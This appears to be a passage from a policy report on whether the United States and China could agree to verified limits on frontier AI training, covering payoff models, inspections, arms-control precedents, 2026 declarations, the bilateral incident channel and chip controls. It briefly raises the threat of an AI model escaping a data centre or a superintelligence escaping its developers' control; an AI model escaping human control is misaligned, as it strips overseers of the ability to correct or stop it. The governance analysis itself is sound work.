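With these numbers, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

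Now suppose that if either country races, there is a chance q of a catastrophe, which leaves both with −10 instead of the number in the table. If China holds back, racing is worth 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q, to the United States. Restraint is still worth 3, so it is the better choice when q is above 1/14, or about 7%.

However, if China races, the United States gets 1 − 11q by racing too and −10q by holding back, where q is the probability of catastrophe. Racing is better by 1 − q unless catastrophe is certain, because China can cause one anyway. Mutual racing is therefore stable even when both governments fear the risk, since neither gains by stopping alone.

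When q is above 7%, each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also hold back is greater than (1 − q)/(13q).

| Chance of catastrophe | How likely the other side's restraint must be |
|---|---|
| 5% | Restraint never pays |
| 8% | 88% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 8% |

The two governments may also disagree about the risk, q. If Washington put it at 20% and Beijing at 2%, Beijing would race whatever Washington did. Evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

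The calculation assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the risk from 10% to more than 18%, a country would do better to stop even if its rival kept racing.

### What verification changes

Verification can make compliance the better choice even for a government that sees no danger. If such a government signs and then cheats, and inspectors catch it in time, the other side starts racing again and the cheater's payoff falls from 4 to 1. With a detection chance of d, the expected payoff from cheating is 4 − 3d, which drops below the payoff of 3 from complying once d passes one third. For a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, a detection chance of about 11% is enough.

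The threat to resume racing can deter cheating only if inspectors would find a breach while the other side can still catch up. If one secret training run could give the cheater a permanent advantage, the threat would not deter it.

Verification also isn't enough to bring in a state that expects to win the race. If the United States thought it would stay ahead and valued a race at 5 instead of 1, it would refuse mutual restraint, even with perfect inspections, unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 13%.

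A leading state that expects to be far ahead soon may refuse even to exchange warnings about AI accidents. A useful warning has to describe what a model did, and a rival would learn from it what the leader's models can do and where their safeguards fail. The rival could also cite each warning as a reason for the leader to slow down.

The American government agreed to exchange warnings with China even though it expects to lead in AI. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, regards the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leading country may still want to hear about a rival's accidents, because a model that escaped from a Chinese data centre could reach American computers.

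How long the lead will last is uncertain. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is short, and some measures make the lead look even shorter. Wang's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September talks, cites figures from Stanford's AI Index in which the best American model was 39 rating points ahead of the best Chinese one, meaning that people preferred the American model's answers about 55% of the time. But these votes measure how much users like the answers, and a model that wins only slightly more votes may still be far better at AI research.

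Because so much is unknown, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, Clark reports in *Import AI 473*. That advice is compatible with preparing for a treaty, since a country without working inspections can't choose verified limits on AI training later. But it counts against signing a treaty that would be hard to leave.

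### Have great powers ever given up a weapon like this?

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. President Nixon, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969, when the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an attack. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing it.

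The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted arms limits that left them alternatives. They stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963 but could still test underground. In 1987 they agreed to give up intermediate-range missiles on land but kept missiles on submarines and aircraft.

Supporters of arms control can cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) gave up nationwide missile defences for thirty years. A sceptic would answer that those defences barely worked, and that both countries could rely on the threat of retaliation instead. The halt to nuclear testing is a better counterexample. By 1996 the United States, Russia and China had all stopped explosive tests, which made it harder to develop new kinds of warhead. But they already had reliable designs and could study them with computer simulations.

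Rivals have also kept to limits on weapons they already had. The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, partly through treaties with inspections. Enemies can therefore comply with verified limits for decades, though they might not forgo a new weapon that neither of them has yet.

Advocates of a treaty have a stronger reply, that earlier weapons did not act on their own. If a government came to believe that a superintelligence would probably escape its control, building one would no longer look like an advantage, and the lack of a precedent would matter less.

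Under a cap on training, armies could also keep using existing models as a partial substitute for more advanced ones. That might satisfy a general who wants help with logistics or intelligence, but not one who fears that the enemy is secretly building something much better.

#### Three forms a regime could take

Of the three arrangements that Emery-Xu and colleagues compare, the one with the strongest precedent resembles the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty combined with norms on how states use the technology. Countries that have the technology keep it, and the others agree not to acquire it. For AI, this might stop dangerous models from spreading, but it would leave the United States and China free to race each other.

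Verified restrictions on development would address more of the danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the difficulties of checking advanced AI may not have technical solutions.

The third option Emery-Xu and colleagues consider is an international monopoly, in which one body builds the most advanced AI for everyone. Monitoring could be less invasive because inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody else was building it, though states might lose some sovereignty. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working. The country leading in AI would also have to decide when to hand over its models, and its rival would have the same reason for suspicion. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three options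 is most feasible.

The record is much better for modest agreements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that could cause a nuclear explosion. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It covers releases of radioactive material that cross a border and could affect another country's safety, which gives governments a standard for deciding whether they must send a warning.

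### What governments signed in 2026

On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They represented the European Commission and 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. Nobody signed for the United States or China.

The Call has three requests:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks;
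- governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation;
- members of the United Nations should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

The institution would be close to the kind of body a treaty needs, but the leaders asked states only to explore it. They also kept the older idea of testing models before release, which misses internal prototypes.

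Some of the same governments went further in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it on 9 November, along with the chief executives of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Germany and Spain had joined the earlier Call but did not sign in Paris. The French presidency published the same text as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

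The most specific duties fall on developers. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to build mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use. Companies thus accepted that a safeguard should exist before release, which is unusual in an international text, but they did not agree on when they must shut a model down.

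Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about systemic risks. They also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. Policymakers, researchers and developers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They will share information about serious incidents and explore whether they need a new mechanism to do so.

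The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it, and neither did any Chinese developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not, so the most advanced developers that joined are headquartered outside the signatory states' jurisdiction.

The Netherlands and Japan have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms supply equipment and materials that advanced chip factories need. If both governments made these exports conditional on safety rules, the conditions would eventually affect every frontier developer. However, both countries would suffer serious consequences, because they depend on the United States for their defence and ASML's machines contain American parts.

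### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for incidents.

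The United States and China even use different names for the AI safety channel they agreed to set up. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using its usual term for AI, while the Chinese version refers to AI Dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term.

#### Why the two sides wanted a channel

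A false alarm earlier in the year showed a possible use for such a channel. Wang retells a CNN story that an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the war with Iran. The chatbot's output wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were airborne and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. Neither government has linked the two events, so the timing may be a coincidence.

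A call to Beijing might have exposed that error, but only if Beijing had answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

The channel also lacks basic rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments had not publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. According to Wang, they had not settled who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. The sender could use that authority to stay silent about anything embarrassing, and the receiver could use it to demand an explanation whenever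 it wanted to learn about the other side's models.

#### What happened in November

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the US-China dialogue on AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) stresses that the dialogue does not commit either country to slowing AI development.

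Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new one is broader, but neither government has explained how the other could check compliance. A person who took two seconds to approve each of a machine's recommendations would also still count as involved.

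Trump told NBC that the US and Chinese leaders favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

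It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI risks, but it does not mention a session or a working channel. Bessent did not mention either one in his reported remarks the next day. The leaders' conversation therefore produced a principle for military AI and an undefined wish for guardrails, with no public sign that the channel had opened. Xi and Trump expected to meet again in Miami in December.

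### What China has said it wants

In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he had asked for shared rules and technical standards. China's Foreign Ministry said on 28 September that it was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik.

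Those statements are friendlier to international rules than Trump's, but none includes an offer to cap or pause training. Chinese leaders and state-backed media also dismissed Amodei's September plan as fearmongering meant to help the United States, while Trump called fears of AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Each side suggested that the other would gain from a slowdown, which may be a sincere belief or an excuse.

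The United States and China could sign a promise to prevent "major risks" and each mean something different. Chinese uses one word, 安全, for both safety (usually preventing accidents) and security (protection against attackers). Yuyuan Tantian's *摘下中美AI合作"低垂的果实"* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, adds that Americans worry about a disaster for humanity, while Chinese officials worry more about concrete harms from using AI.

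The commentary also identifies "low-hanging fruit", on which experts from both countries already agree. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who takes part in unofficial talks with Americans, told Yuyuan Tantian that an incident channel and measures against the misuse of AI both serve China's interests. A person close to the Chinese negotiators said that the two sides had mostly stated their positions in September because time was short.

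China's position in the race also affects which terms it can accept. An equal cap on both countries would suit the country that is behind, because it could catch up as far as the cap. A freeze that left each country with its existing models and chips would suit the country that is ahead. A Chinese government that called for restraint might therefore still reject an American draft.

### Chip controls as leverage and obstacle

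Advanced chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in exchange for accepting inspections. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Washington could promise better chips to a country that let inspectors monitor them, and stop selling them after a breach.

The offer is worth less if China no longer wants the chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Renting computing power may matter more to them than buying these chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department announced new limits that also cover chips in the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent it.

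If Chinese developers can't easily replace those chips, the controls give Washington bargaining power and could lengthen the American lead, which would make an American slowdown less risky. But Washington can bargain with the controls only if it is willing to trade them away. Wang reports that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said chip controls were not on the agenda in September. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them as a source of fresh friction in November.

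Controls can also make a treaty harder to verify. They give buyers a reason to smuggle and hide chips, but inspectors need owners to declare them. They also encourage China to build its own factories outside the supply chain that other countries could track. MIRI's agreement would let outsiders rent monitored chips in member countries, where inspectors could see how they were used. The November rule discourages that kind of renting, and a Chinese company that can't rent abroad will train more at home.

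### Would American voters and senators accept a treaty?

Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, and 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

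Both polls were taken before the incidents of 2026, which may have strengthened these views. But people often support safety in general and resist a specific sacrifice it requires. The answers don't show what voters would want if China refused to join, or if a treaty brought Chinese inspectors to California.

A US president needs 67 of the 100 senators to approve a formal treaty. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, after long hearings on its inspections. In 1999 only 48 senators voted for the ban on all nuclear tests, and some opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. Even after the Republican losses in the November 2026 elections, neither party is likely to have 67 seats, so a treaty would probably need votes from both. A president could sign an executive agreement without a Senate vote, but China would know that the next president could cancel it.

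### How a treaty would answer a breach

The usual first response to a suspected breach is more inspection, because a single alarm can easily be false. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival will carry out a prohibited run this year, and a monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of cases with such a run and 5% of cases without one. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has cheated is only 27%. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also finds a violation, the chance rises to 87%. Waiting for the second check leaves a government less time to stop the run, but acting on the first alarm will usually mean punishing an innocent country.

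If inspectors confirm the breach, members could stop selling chips to the violator and close their markets to its AI products. This would hurt a country that depends on imports, but the violator could continue a training run on the chips it already had. It could also retaliate. When Washington raised tariffs in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that many electronic products need. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that American officials were still trying to restore the supply in September. The United States and China can each hurt the other's economy, which may discourage cheating but may also discourage either from imposing a penalty.

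If one of these two countries broke the treaty, the main penalty would be that the other resumed racing. The UN Security Council could not force either to comply because both have a veto, and no smaller group of states could force them either.

#### Countries that stay outside

A treaty can make staying out unattractive. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Companies in countries that stayed out would have lost customers and suppliers, and eventually every UN member joined. MIRI's coalition would similarly ban members from trading chips with non-members. This works as long as the members include the few countries that make the chips and the machines used to manufacture them.

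Rewards could also encourage states to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to members that don't have nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could offer cheap access to monitored chips, approved models and training for scientists. This would address the concern in the Call for Control that safety rules might widen the gap between countries in access to AI. But a non-member that already had enough chips and expected a decisive advantage would have little reason to join.

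#### Sabotage and force

Some states might try to stop a dangerous project even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country bidding for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage the effort, first by cyberattack and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. They thought this threat could deter such bids. However, nuclear deterrence relies on both sides being able to recognise an attack, whereas no one has agreed which training run would count as a bid for dominance.

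Sabotage may not work for long either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by building a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. A country whose main data centre was destroyed might spread its remaining chips among many small sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. It might also stop cooperating with any inspectors it had admitted.

An attack is most plausible against a weak country and most dangerous against China, Russia or the United States. The target country would have minutes or hours to decide whether the attack was meant to stop one training run or start a war. If the damaged data centre also ran military systems, the country's generals might assume the worst. The attacker could also be wrong, as the American analysts were about the Chinese ship.

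Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that a state must present its evidence and allow time for an inspection before it uses force. They could also keep military command systems out of the data centres that train frontier models, so that an attack on one would not look like an attack on the other. An accused government would still need a quick way to explain itself. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September would suit this purpose once they decide who answers it.
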